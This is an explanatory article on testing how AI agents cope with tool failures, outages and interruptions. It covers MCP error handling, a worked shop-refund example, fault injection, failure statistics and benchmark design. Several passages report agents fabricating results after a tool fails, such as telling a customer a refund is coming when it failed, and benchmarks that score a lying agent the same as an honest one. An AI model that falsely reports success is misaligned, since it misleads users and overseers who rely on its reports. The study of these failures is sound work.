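# Testing how AI agents cope when tools fail or tasks are interrupted

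## What can go wrong between an agent and its tools

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Most of these actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to an outside program such as a database or a payment service. The agent framework is ordinary software that connects the model to these programs. It runs the tool calls, keeps the conversation and in some cases repeats a failed call without involving the model. Servers can go down, permissions can lapse, networks can lose messages, and whole sessions can crash with the work half done. Studies of recovery look at what the agent does after such a failure and whether its report to the user is true.

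Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and the current version dates from July 2026 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*).

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that both items in an order, a $48 kettle and a $35 toaster, arrived broken, and asks for a refund. The shop's agent has three tools: one looks up orders, one issues refunds and one files tickets for the warehouse. The shop is invented, but the messages between the agent and its tools follow the Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026).

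The framework first requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, description and schema (a formal account of the arguments the tool accepts). The framework passes this list to the model along with the customer's message, and the model responds with a call to look up the order. The framework sends the call to the server, which returns a few lines of text listing the two items and their prices. The framework adds this text to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which then issues a call to refund $83. After receiving confirmation, the model makes another call to file the ticket, then writes to the customer that the money is on its way.

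If a shop's payment service fails, the model receives that information only if a program reports the failure as text. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) write in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that "the failure reaches the model only as text inside that history". They call the first request to the model that contains a failed result the decision step, because the model's next action depends on how it interprets that text.

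An agent that seems to ignore a failure may never have received the error message. MCP has two channels for errors. A tool execution error, such as a failed web service or a date in the wrong format, is returned as an ordinary result with the flag `isError: true`. The specification says frameworks should pass these errors on to the model. A protocol error means the request itself was wrong, for example because it named a tool the server does not have. The specification only permits frameworks to pass these on, and the guide to the protocol's own software kit, Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, describes them as errors the model never sees.

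### Breaking the refund call

Web services attach a three-digit status code to each reply, and some codes make it fairly clear what to do next. Code 429 means that the client has sent too many requests in a given time. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012), the standard that defines it, lets the server add a Retry-After header with the number of seconds to wait. The standard's example is 3,600 seconds, and a customer in a live chat would want to know about an hour's wait. Code 503 means that the server is temporarily overloaded or down for scheduled maintenance, according to the official definition quoted in a vendor's guide, Azion's *http 503 service unavailable*. In both cases the agent should wait and try the same call again.

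Code 403 is a refusal. If the agent's credentials don't allow refunds, repeating the request won't help, and the agent should stop and tell somebody who can grant permission. A badly formed call also keeps failing if repeated unchanged, but it will succeed once the agent corrects it. For example, the model might have sent the amount as "eighty-three dollars" where the tool expects a number.

Tools can also disappear. MCP lets a server change its list of tools and notify frameworks that have subscribed to changes. Say the shop has replaced its refund tool with one that handles both refunds and store credit. An agent working from the old list gets an "unknown tool" error, if the framework relays it. The agent should then fetch the current list and look for another tool that can issue the refund the customer asked for, not just store credit.

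A truncated result gives no such signal. Suppose the order lookup returns only the first line, the kettle, but otherwise looks normal. The agent refunds $48, receives a genuine confirmation, files a ticket and tells the customer that the order is settled. No call has returned an error, but the customer is $35 short. To catch the mistake, the agent would have to compare the result with other information it has, such as the customer's mention of two items.

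The timeout is the awkward case because the model gets the same message whether or not the request was carried out. Suppose an agent requests a refund, and the framework waits 30 seconds, gives up, and writes into the conversation that the request timed out. The request may never have reached the payment service, the service may still be working on it, or the refund may have gone through and only the confirmation got lost. Rate limiting can produce the same message, since Nottingham and Fielding note that a server under heavy load may drop connections instead of sending a 429.

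In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) point out that a retry risks a duplicate effect, here a second $83 refund, while not retrying may leave the task unfinished. Woo and colleagues likewise warn that a timeout alone does not show that the action failed to take effect. The agent should first check the outside system, for instance by reading the order again to see whether a refund appears on it. This check is called reconciliation. Another protection is an idempotency key, a label that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request. If the order lookup timed out instead, the agent could retry without these precautions, because reading an order twice changes nothing. The agent therefore needs to know what the call does, as well as the error text, to choose the right response.

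Woo and colleagues sort errors by the correct next action. The agent should repeat the call after a transient error, correct the call after a fixable one, and stop and tell the user after an unrecoverable one. A fourth group, ambiguous errors such as a missing file, has no single correct action. Small models often choose the wrong action even in the simple cases. When a transient error appeared in the tool's reply, as is usual, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call at most 37% of the time, and one of the five never did. Larger commercial models may well do better, but the agent loop itself doesn't make a model retry.

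### Explicit or silent, brief or lasting

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) distinguishes faults, errors and failures, and *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to tool calls. A fault is the underlying cause, such as a misconfigured payment server. A failure is a departure from expected behaviour that the client can observe, such as an error message instead of a confirmation. Because the agent sees only the failure, it has to guess which fault caused it.

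An explicit failure returns an error that the agent can read, while a silent failure looks like success but delivers wrong, stale or partial data, as the truncated order did. (Some papers write "loud" and "quiet", or call silent failures "implicit".) Failures also differ in duration. Iannillo and colleagues define a transient failure as one that is short and clears without help, an intermittent failure as one that alternates between faulty and correct behaviour in bursts, and a permanent failure as one that recurs on every call until somebody outside repairs the cause. An outage is a period when a tool is unavailable, so repeated calls all fail.

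| What happens | Explicit or silent | Duration | Sound response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit (429) | Explicit | Usually transient | Wait as long as the reply asks, then retry |
| Overloaded server (503) | Explicit | Transient or intermittent; sometimes a long outage | Retry a few times with pauses, then report |
| Amount in the wrong format | Explicit | Permanent for that exact call | Correct the call |
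| Permission denied (403) | Explicit | Permanent until somebody grants access | Stop and report |
| Refund tool removed | Explicit, if the error reaches the model | Permanent | Use an equivalent tool, or stop and report |
| Order lookup cut short | Silent | Any | Compare with other information and look again |
| Timeout on the refund | Explicit about the delay, silent about the money | Any | Check for a refund before repeating the call |
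| Refund made, confirmation lost | Same text as any timeout | The refund itself is complete | Check, then go on to the ticket |

It is hard to tell from a single reply how long a failure will last. A 503 error that will clear in two seconds can look identical to one that will last all day, and the agent can find out only by trying again, so a sensible policy limits retries. Rate limits also vary in duration. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), which tests agents under simulated production failures, treats an ordinary 429 error as recoverable by retrying and a suspended account as not. Intermittent failures are also misleading because one successful retry does not show that the tool is healthy; a refund may go through and the next call to the same server may fail.

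*When Tools Fail* (2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark in which each failure is either explicit or silent, and either transient or permanent. When a permanent failure leaves no other way to complete a task, the benchmark counts stopping as correct. In one example, a tool keeps returning corrupted data, and a failing model recognises the corruption but calls the next tool in the chain anyway. This suggests that noticing a failure and acting on it are separate abilities. The shop's agent would make the same mistake if it remarked on an impossible order total and then refunded it.

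Recovery means responding correctly to a failure, and that includes giving up in the right way. An agent that ends a run without a result and does not claim to have one has failed honestly, though ideally it also reports what was unavailable. Fabrication is stating a wrong or unsupported result as fact after a tool has failed. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) explains that this difference matters because a person or program using the output can act on "the data is unavailable", but has no reason to question a confident false answer. The tool's behaviour does not determine the agent's. An agent can receive a clear 503 and still tell the customer that the refund is on its way, or it can receive a silently truncated order, notice the missing toaster and say so.

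### Three kinds of interruption

So far, the agent has kept running and the customer has stuck to one request. Research on "interruption" also covers cases where the agent stops running or the customer changes the request, as well as the lost confirmation. These three situations require different responses.

The lost confirmation interrupts a single action. The agent still has its full conversation and only has to find out whether the refund happened.

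A crash or a lost session interrupts the whole run. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents do AI research for 12 to 24 hours, treats such breaks as inevitable and lists rate limits, network failures, machine crashes and spending caps among the causes. For one of its agents, the software saves the conversation after every turn and rebuilds it on restart. The saved record can end in a tool call with no result. If the shop's record ended with a request for an $83 refund, it would again be unclear whether the refund went through, and anything held only in the crashed program's memory would also be lost. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes that a replacement worker should be able to tell from the stored records alone which work is complete, which is pending and which outside effects remain uncertain. A saved state from which a task can resume is called a checkpoint.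 It preserves what the agent knew at the time, which may not match what the payment service has done since.

Users can also interrupt a task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests agents on long web tasks in which the user adds to the request, revises it or retracts it partway through. The shop's customer might ask for a replacement toaster as well, decide to keep the kettle, or drop the complaint. Timing matters because the agent can just change its plan before it makes the refund call, but afterwards it has to recover the money. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) looks at models cut off while they are still reasoning, including by users who only want a quick partial answer, and points out that the usual remedy of aborting and starting again throws away useful partial work. In all these cases the tools still work and a message tells the agent what has changed, so an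 agent that handles changes of mind well may still be poor at working out what a crashed session left behind.

### Causing failures on purpose

Natural failures are too irregular for comparing agents, so testers use fault injection, which means deliberately causing failures at controlled points to see how a system responds. It began in the 1970s with hardware, when experimenters shorted connections on circuit boards and observed the effects. Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, used physical faults on a prototype to check whether the safeguards of a fault-tolerant computer worked.

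Netflix popularized the practice of deliberately causing failures in live systems. Its program Chaos Monkey shuts down random virtual machines running the company's services, during working hours when engineers can respond. Its "Chaos Kong" exercises simulate the loss of an entire Amazon data-centre region. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) gave the practice its name and described it as a form of experiment. One example tests the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. Engineers would make every request to it fail for a small group of users, leave a control group alone, and compare how many streams each group starts per second. If the rest of the system copes, the rates should be about equal.

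*Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, 2025) proposed applying chaos engineering to groups of cooperating agents, with the failures confined to isolated environments, whereas Netflix prefers to experiment on its real service. Gupta applied it to single agents by wrapping each tool in code that sometimes returns an error or an altered reply. Iannillo and colleagues observe that shutting down servers would miss many of the failures that matter here, because a tool's reply can be well formed and still wrong. Their injector sits between the agent and the server, and can return an error in the server's place, delay or withhold the reply, or change words in it.

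A run of the same task with no injected failure, called a clean run, serves as the control, like Netflix's control group. The comparison is more complicated than Netflix's because the agent chooses its own calls. If it never tries to issue the refund, a failure planted in the refund tool never occurs, and testers learn nothing about recovery from that run. They therefore have to record exposure, which is whether the agent encountered the planned failure.

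## Records of how tools fail in practice

Testers who inject failures have to decide which ones to cause and how often. Those choices affect the results, since an agent that handles brief timeouts well may still do badly when a tool is permanently unavailable. The most detailed evidence of how tools fail in practice comes from public bug reports, which over-represent some failures and miss others. Logs from agents in real use would be better, but companies publish little from them.

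### What people report about MCP servers

Iannillo and colleagues based their fault injector on reported problems with public MCP servers. In September 2025 they gathered 1,774 active open-source repositories (online folders where developers keep a program's code). From each one they took up to 200 recent issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed changes to the code), and the discussion under each. They filtered these threads by keyword and removed duplicates, build problems and non-English threads, which left 57,240.

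GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then sorted the threads at a cost of about $800. It labelled each thread with a failure mode, meaning the form in which the failure reaches the agent, and a persistence: permanent, intermittent or transient. It labelled 42,411 threads as not describing a failure. Of the other 14,829, it left the mode or persistence of 1,005 uncertain. The remaining 13,824 make up the mix.

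| Failure mode | Permanent | Intermittent | Transient | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 9,075 | 669 | 97 | 71.2% |
| Wrong content in a valid format | 1,733 | 155 | 1 | 13.7% |
| No reply at all | 963 | 167 | 4 | 8.2% |
| Invalid format | 511 | 47 | 1 | 4.0% |
| Late reply | 157 | 51 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake in the content | 177 | 15 | 0 | 1.4% |
| Share of reports | 91.3% | 8.0% | 0.75% | 100% |

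Each share is a count divided by 13,824. The share for permanent explicit errors is 9,075 ÷ 13,824, or 65.6%, and the injector picks this failure with that probability. Transient failures account for only 104 reports.

Explicit error messages often give an agent little it can act on. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) collected 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used MCP servers and found that only 949 tell the caller what to do next. Of 67 such instructions for credential errors, 62 say to run a terminal command, change a configuration or visit a web page. An agent that can only call the server's own tools can't do any of these. The counts cover messages that servers could return, so they don't show how often agents receive each one.

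To check the sorting, two senior researchers on Iannillo's team independently labelled 117 threads, and a third settled their disagreements. The team reports Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It was 0.93 for failure mode and 0.80 for persistence. Both values are high, but they appear to measure agreement between the two researchers. If so, they show that the categories are clear, but not that GPT-4o applied them well.

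The sample also covers the largest categories thinly. The researchers drew five threads from each combination of labels, or all of them where there were fewer than five, so they checked only five of the 9,075 permanent explicit errors and five of the 42,411 supposed non-failures. Five checks can't rule out that GPT-4o wrongly dismissed 5% of those non-failures, in which case the mix would be missing about 2,100 reports, more than all the intermittent and transient ones together.

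### Why these shares are not failure rates

Suppose an update breaks the refund tool at the shop from the earlier example, so that every call returns the same error. A developer sees the error on the first attempt, reproduces it easily and files an issue. The order lookup, on the other hand, times out once in every 200 calls and works on the second try. With 10,000 lookups a day, it fails 50 times daily, but probably nobody ever reports it. The mined data then contains one record of the refund failure and none of the timeouts.

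Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that the mix reflects failure reports, "not operational failure rates", and they call it a stress profile because GitHub issues over-represent persistent, reproducible failures. They argue that its shape is still plausible, citing an earlier analysis of 520 software faults from 18 NASA missions in which 61.4% were reliably reproducible. This gives some support to the idea that most bugs in code are persistent, but 61.4% is well below 91.3%, and many of the failures an agent meets, such as rate limits, aren't bugs in the code.

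Another study of issue reports, *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), sorts problems by their underlying cause. It counts 133 issues with configuring servers and tools, and 63 with calling and running tools. In one of the smaller categories, a server writes its log messages to the same channel as its replies, which garbles the replies. Developers are likely to report a fault like that because it stays until somebody edits the code. This study has the same bias as the larger one, so its agreement that lasting faults are important adds little.

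### Servers that disappear

Researchers can avoid the reporting bias by calling the servers themselves, whether or not anyone has complained. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) called 1,869 remote servers on the hosting platform Smithery once a week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in week 12, a loss of nearly 400 servers. The main errors were "bad request" (18.9%) and "internal server error" (16.7%), and the researchers attribute both to deployments that broke as the software around them changed. Some of the "bad request" replies may instead have come from working servers, which can also send them when a request lacks something they need.

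Servers can disappear much faster than that. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of MCP servers open to the internet, found 464 servers in one scan and could not reach 193 of them (41.6%) about three days later. It attributes the turnover to short-lived deployments on shared hosting. A commercial payment service is presumably far more stable than a typical server in either sample, so neither number is a good estimate for the tools a business would rely on. But both numbers show that lasting loss of tools is common in the public MCP ecosystem, and that the 91.3% isn't just a result of who files bug reports.

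Tools also change while their server stays up. Liu and colleagues studied the version histories of 515 MCP servers and found that the latest versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. An agent with saved instructions for the old tools would have trouble using many of these, though some modifications only reword a description. The problem is older than MCP. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 55.6% of the web services in ToolBench, an earlier benchmark, are no longer available.

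### Failures that nobody notices

In 19.1% of the mined reports, the tool returned wrong or malformed content instead of an error. The real share of these silent failures is probably higher, because people can only report the ones they notice.

In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for failures of this sort in scientific databases that agents reach through ToolUniverse, a collection of research tools. First, an AI agent compared each database's website and documentation with its programming interface (API) and with the wrapper, the code that presents the API to agents as a tool. Where these disagreed, the researchers wrote ordinary scientific requests that would expose the mismatch, without telling the agent under test to look for one. They then checked the results for 15 databases by hand.

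Of the 91 confirmed silent failures, 52 came from the API and 25 from the wrapper. Missing data was the most frequent problem. For example, the API of BiGG Models, a database of metabolic models, returns an empty organism field for one entry, although other parts of the website show the organism. An agent that reads the empty field can't tell that the information exists. The agent in the tests generally told the user when a service was down or refused access, but it often failed to mention that results might be cut short.

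The 91 failures came from 198 test cases, but 46% is not a failure rate for ordinary use, because Singh and colleagues tested gaps they already suspected. The GitHub shares are not failure rates either. The test results show that silent failures are easy to find in established databases, and that many arise before the model has read anything.

Some failed tool calls return a success code. Fan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *MCPToolBench++*, ran models on live MCP tools and found replies that had status code 200, which means success, but contained a message that the request had failed. In one case, a map service returned 200 with the message "Geocoding failed". A model that reads the text can catch this, but monitoring software that counts status codes will record a success, so error logs can undercount failures even when an agent has seen them.

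### Error rates from agents at work

There is no good public figure for how often agents' tool calls fail in production. The available numbers come from a few companies, benchmarks and events, and they measure different things.

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks each, using 36 production MCP servers that return real rate limits and temporary errors. About 6,900 of the 20,000 runs failed, and a language model classified each failure by its main cause. It attributed 36.7% of the failures to problems with tool use. Most of these were the agent's own mistakes, which were calling no tools (10.5% of all failures), choosing the wrong one (9.0%) or sending malformed arguments (6.9%). In the other 10.3%, the agent met an error and failed to recover from it.

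That 10.3% comes to roughly 700 runs, or between 3% and 4% of all runs. Agents must have met errors more often than this, because the figure leaves out runs in which the agent got past an error and passed the task, as well as runs that failed mainly for another reason. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed MCP-Atlas runs and set aside 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. Broken tools, bad tasks or grading mistakes may have caused those 12 failures.

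A few sources report enough to work out how often tool calls fail. Stefan Heule and Jediah Katz of Cursor, which makes a coding agent, write in *Continually improving our agent harness* that a focused effort brought all of Cursor's tool calls to "at least 2 or often 3 9s of reliability", meaning that at least 99%, and often 99.9%, succeed. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) describes a workshop where data curators without a technical background used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *LH-Bench* (2026) logged the errors of three coding agents in 96 runs that turned visual designs into working code. *EmailBench* (2026) tests agents on office email tasks.

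| Source | Tool calls | Failures | Rate | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EmailBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,170 | 4 | 0.3% | The API reports an error or a failed change |
| Heule and Katz | Not given | Not given | At most 1%, often 0.1% | Not defined |
| *Agents for Everyone* | 5,816 | 57 | 1.0% | Wrong arguments or an error reply |
| *LH-Bench* | 8,123 | 419 | 5.2% | Timeouts, missing files, refused permissions and similar |

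Among the three sources that give counts, the highest failure rate is about 15 times the lowest, probably partly because they define failure differently. Coding agents often try to open a file to find out whether it exists, and *LH-Bench* counts a missing file as a failure. *EmailBench* records lookups of missing items separately from failed changes. Cursor's engineers track "expected" errors, such as timeouts, vendor outages and attempts to read missing files, separately from unknown errors, which they treat as bugs in their own software. Heule and Katz don't say whether Cursor's reliability figure includes the expected errors. None of the four rates separates isolated failures from outages.

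Failure rates also differ between tools, which an average over all tools would hide. In the search tasks of Fan and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 scored almost the same on choosing a tool and filling in its arguments (0.728 and 0.732). When the calls ran, however, Claude's produced the right result 62% of the time and Kimi's 37%. Claude had picked Google's search tool more often, and that tool failed less than its competitors.

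The model behind an agent is itself a remote service, and the agent stops when that service stops. *State of AI Engineering*, from the monitoring software company Datadog, covers calls to language models by more than a thousand Datadog customers. In February 2026, 5% of these calls returned an error, and 60% of the errors were rate limits. In March, 2% of calls returned an error, and almost a third of the errors, nearly 8.4 million, were rate limits. Rate-limit errors fell from about 3% of calls to under 0.7% within a month, so one month's rate does not reliably predict the next month's.

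Datadog's live data cover calls to models, so they can't simply stand in for data on tool calls, but they are the best available sign of how much the GitHub mix understates brief failures. Rate limits, which usually clear by themselves, were the most common error in Datadog's data, while transient failures of every kind make up 0.75% of the mined reports. But Datadog warns that when long-running agents hit a limit, their retries add to the load and can turn a short overload into a sustained failure.

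*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides almost 18,000 real coding sessions from developers who agreed to share them, including 2 million tool calls and the values those calls returned. Counting the errors in these logs and checking how often the next call succeeded may give better estimates of how often tools fail and agents recover. The dataset already shows that users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns.

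## Why standard benchmarks keep tools working

In everyday use, tools time out, change and disappear, but most benchmarks for agents leave out such failures. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, and people use it mainly to compare models. If a tool fails for one model and works for another, the comparison is unfair, so there is good reason to remove accidental failures. Fairness is a weaker reason to avoid failures that testers plan and apply equally to every model, although most existing scoring rules couldn't grade the results.

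### ToolBench and its replacement

ToolBench, a benchmark from 2023, relied on 16,464 live web services (APIs) from an online marketplace. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reran part of the ToolBench evaluation months after the benchmark's release, with the same models and settings. The table compares pass rates, the share of tasks that a grading model counted as passed. ToolLLaMA is an open model trained on ToolBench's own data.

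| Model and method | Reported | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, single line of reasoning | 41.5% | 35.2% |
| GPT-3.5, searching over alternatives | 54.5% | 53.2% |
| ToolLLaMA, single line of reasoning | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| ToolLLaMA, searching over alternatives | 57.0% | 34.0% |

ToolLLaMA with search fell from first place to third, so the instability affected the ranking as well as the scores.

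The scoring method was also part of the cause, along with broken APIs. ToolBench used GPT-3.5 to judge whether each task was solvable, and counted any task judged unsolvable as a pass regardless of the agent's answer. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 with search three times under identical conditions and got pass rates of 50.5%, 46.5% and 55.0%.

They also called every API in the collection. Only 44.4% of the calls succeeded, while 49.2% failed because the API was unavailable and 6.4% because they lacked authorisation. Mo and colleagues describe the APIs in both failing groups, 55.6% of the total, as no longer available. That is too strong, because more than half of the "unavailable" results (4,247 of 8,095) were parsing errors caused by mistakes in processing the local copy of the API documentation. Without these errors, the share of failing APIs drops to about 30%, though some of the wrongly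 parsed APIs may also have been unavailable.

StableToolBench puts a virtual server between the agent and the APIs. The server handles each call as follows:

1. It looks for a saved reply to the same API call with the same arguments, and returns that reply if there is one.
2. If there is none, it calls the real API and returns the reply if the call succeeds.
3. If the real API is unavailable, GPT-4 Turbo makes up a reply from the API's documentation and up to five examples of real calls.
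4. The server saves the new reply, real or simulated, for next time.

To test this design, Guo and colleagues took down 10%, 20% and 50% of the working tools. Without the virtual server, scores dropped considerably. With it, GPT-4 using search solved 69.7% of tasks when every tool was up and 69.9% when half were down.

That is what a benchmark designer wants, but it also means the agent never encounters the outage. The simulator is instructed to leave the error field empty and to write a useful reply even if the saved examples are mostly error messages. If a weather service is down, the simulator will return a plausible, invented temperature. The agent still sees some failures, because the saved replies include some real errors. Guo and colleagues also had three models screen the tasks for solvability, which cut the test set from 1,100 tasks to 765 and removed cases where the right response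 might have been to stop.

Other designers went further. Kim, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2024), in *SEAL*, replaced all API replies with saved simulations, because calling a simulator on demand still adds random variation. They accept that a language model may fabricate information, but consider "reliable and deterministic APIs" essential for benchmarking. Mo and colleagues kept real tools. They started from 5,588 server configurations, removed every server that needed an access key, and packaged the remaining 70 in a ready-made environment. This makes their benchmark much easier to reproduce, and it also means no agent will encounter an expired key.

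### Failures of the test machine

Agents can also lose points because of the computers that run the test. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, each run in a container, an isolated environment with its own allowance of memory and processing power. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported that the company's own Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's system killed a container as soon as it exceeded its allowance, while the leaderboard's system tolerated brief excesses.

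Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource configurations, from strict enforcement of the allowance to no limit, with the same Claude model, agent framework and tasks. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement, a larger gap than often separates leaderboard positions.

Crashes don't explain most of the difference. Tripling the strict allowance cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but scores did not change significantly (p = 0.40), because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised success by almost 4 points, because agents could use methods that need more memory. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of Python packages, which exhausts a tight allowance, while others write the mathematics from scratch. Different limits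 therefore favour different models.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, giving agents five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations are documented and matched.

Removing these crashes loses no information about recovery, because when a container dies, the run ends and the agent gets no error message and no chance to try a method that uses less memory. A memory limit that returned a readable error and let the agent continue would be a reasonable test of recovery, but that would be a planned failure.

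Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since removed many accidental failures. The release notes for version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026) list nine tasks whose external dependencies had changed since the benchmark was built, and eight whose resources were too small for at least one valid solution. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* compares scores before and after the repairs, which covered 28 of the 89 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, while some other combinations of model and agent barely changed. The broken tasks evidently distorted the ranking much less than the scores. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that 19 agents stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 means an identical order).

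For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers adopted Anthropic's method. They describe running the tasks with a large surplus of resources and then choosing settings that don't affect the final scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach, although Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. The remaining errors are mostly model refusals and replies that exceed the maximum length. Under the benchmark's new versioning rules, everyone has to rerun the tests after any change to the agent's resources.

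### How benchmarks score an agent that rightly stops

τ-bench tests customer-service agents in a simulated shop and a simulated airline. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built its tools as deterministic Python functions, so the same call on the same database always has the same result. The tools do return errors for invalid requests, such as a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but they don't go down. An agent can therefore practise correcting its own mistakes without ever facing an outage.

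A run scores 1 only if the final database exactly matches the single correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the required information, such as the amount of a refund. Otherwise it scores 0. To make sure that only one outcome was possible, Yao and colleagues repeatedly revised the customers' instructions and ran each shop task more than 40 times to find ambiguities. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains that this approach is attractive because a program can check success without subjective judgments.

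The approach doesn't work if the refund tool fails permanently. The table applies τ-bench's rule to the $83 refund from the earlier example, assuming the task doesn't require particular words in the agent's messages.

| What the agent does | Score if the target includes the refund | Score if the target is an unchanged database |
|---|---|---|
| Says the refund could not be made | 0 | 1 |
| Says the refund is on its way | 0 | 1 |
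| Says nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Issues store credit without asking | 0 | 0 |

With the usual target, the honest agent does no better than the one that lies to the customer. Changing the target to let the honest agent pass also lets the lying agent pass. Requiring certain words in the reply would help a little, but simple text matching can miss a paraphrase or the word "not".

τ-bench already has tasks that show this weakness. Some customers ask for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is to leave the database alone. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that only returned empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o, which passed about 35%.

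SWE-bench doesn't reward stopping either. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts a bug as resolved only if the agent's patch (its proposed change to the code) applies successfully and all the associated tests pass. An agent that submits no patch and reports that a package server was down gets the same result as one that submits a broken patch and claims the bug is fixed. The designers made such failures less likely by dropping candidate tasks that had installation or runtime errors.

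Failures during grading can also count against the agent. SWE-bench's guide to its results separately labels likely infrastructure failures, such as a browser that never started, but these cases stay in the counts of unresolved tasks and errors.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) introduces a rule for scoring how agents respond to tool failure. Each task asks for a value that only a tool can supply, and the tool always returns something unusable. A second model receives the tool's stated purpose and its reply, then classifies the agent's answer as an honest report of the failure, a refusal with a false reason, a value with a warning, or a fabrication. Only an honest report counts as correct.

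In the main test, on 688 tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 14.1% of answers were fabrications or refusals with a false reason. Conventional accuracy scoring would have given every answer a zero, whether or not it was honest. A drawback of the new rule is that it relies on a model's judgment instead of a database comparison. In a small sample of 30 answers, the judge agreed with human labels on 94.4% of those that fell within the main analysis.

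### Do the reasons justify leaving outages out?

Zhu and colleagues argue that an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. An outage during a coding test violates this principle because a good programmer may fail for reasons unrelated to programming. Their checklist recommends keeping services available, freezing the environment, and ending the evaluation if an API is interrupted. Similarly, Terminal-Bench's maintainers say version 3.0 allows open internet access because agents show their capabilities best with their full set of tools. But when a test is meant to measure recovery, the same principle supports including outages, as long as a capable agent can reach an outcome that counts as correct.

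Accidental outages are a serious problem for benchmarks that measure consistency. τ-bench, by Yao and colleagues, measures the chance that an agent succeeds in all of several attempts at the same task, which relies on the tools behaving identically each time. If an outage made the task impossible in 5% of runs, even a perfect agent would have only a 66% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.95⁸), and the failures would be counted as the agent's inconsistency.

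Planned failures avoid most of this. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) uses simulated tools and a written plan of faults, including rate limits, timeouts and authorisation failures, and can replay each episode exactly from a fixed random seed. The model may still choose different actions on each run, as it may when no tools fail, so testers need repeated runs either way. The need for repeatability is therefore not a good reason to leave out planned failures.

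Keeping tools working makes it less likely that a broken tool will be mistaken for a bad agent. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes seven recorded failures (4.7%) to broken tasks, including some that involved search engines that didn't work and tests meant to block bots.

It is difficult to identify unfair tool failures after a test has run. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used two AI models to search 895 records of agent runs for tool failures that made a test unfair. The better one, GPT-5.4, found an estimated 74% of the cases that human reviewers confirmed, but judging by the published scores, only about one in six of its flags was correct. Commands often fail during normal work, and the scanner didn't always recognize failures that the designers had intended. For example,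 CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, leaves Python packages uninstalled on purpose.

Testers who inject a failure know when and where it occurred, which removes much of this uncertainty. They still have to separate the model's effect from the agent framework's, since a framework that retries automatically may hide a failure from the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran several models in each of four frameworks and found that the best framework varied with the model and the benchmark. They also recorded whether a run ended normally with a result that could be graded, separately from whether the task succeeded. This distinguishes a crash from a wrong answer, but a run can count as ending normally whether the agent admits it couldn't finish or falsely claims success. Testers studying recovery need to make the same comparison across frameworks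 and also check what the agent reported.

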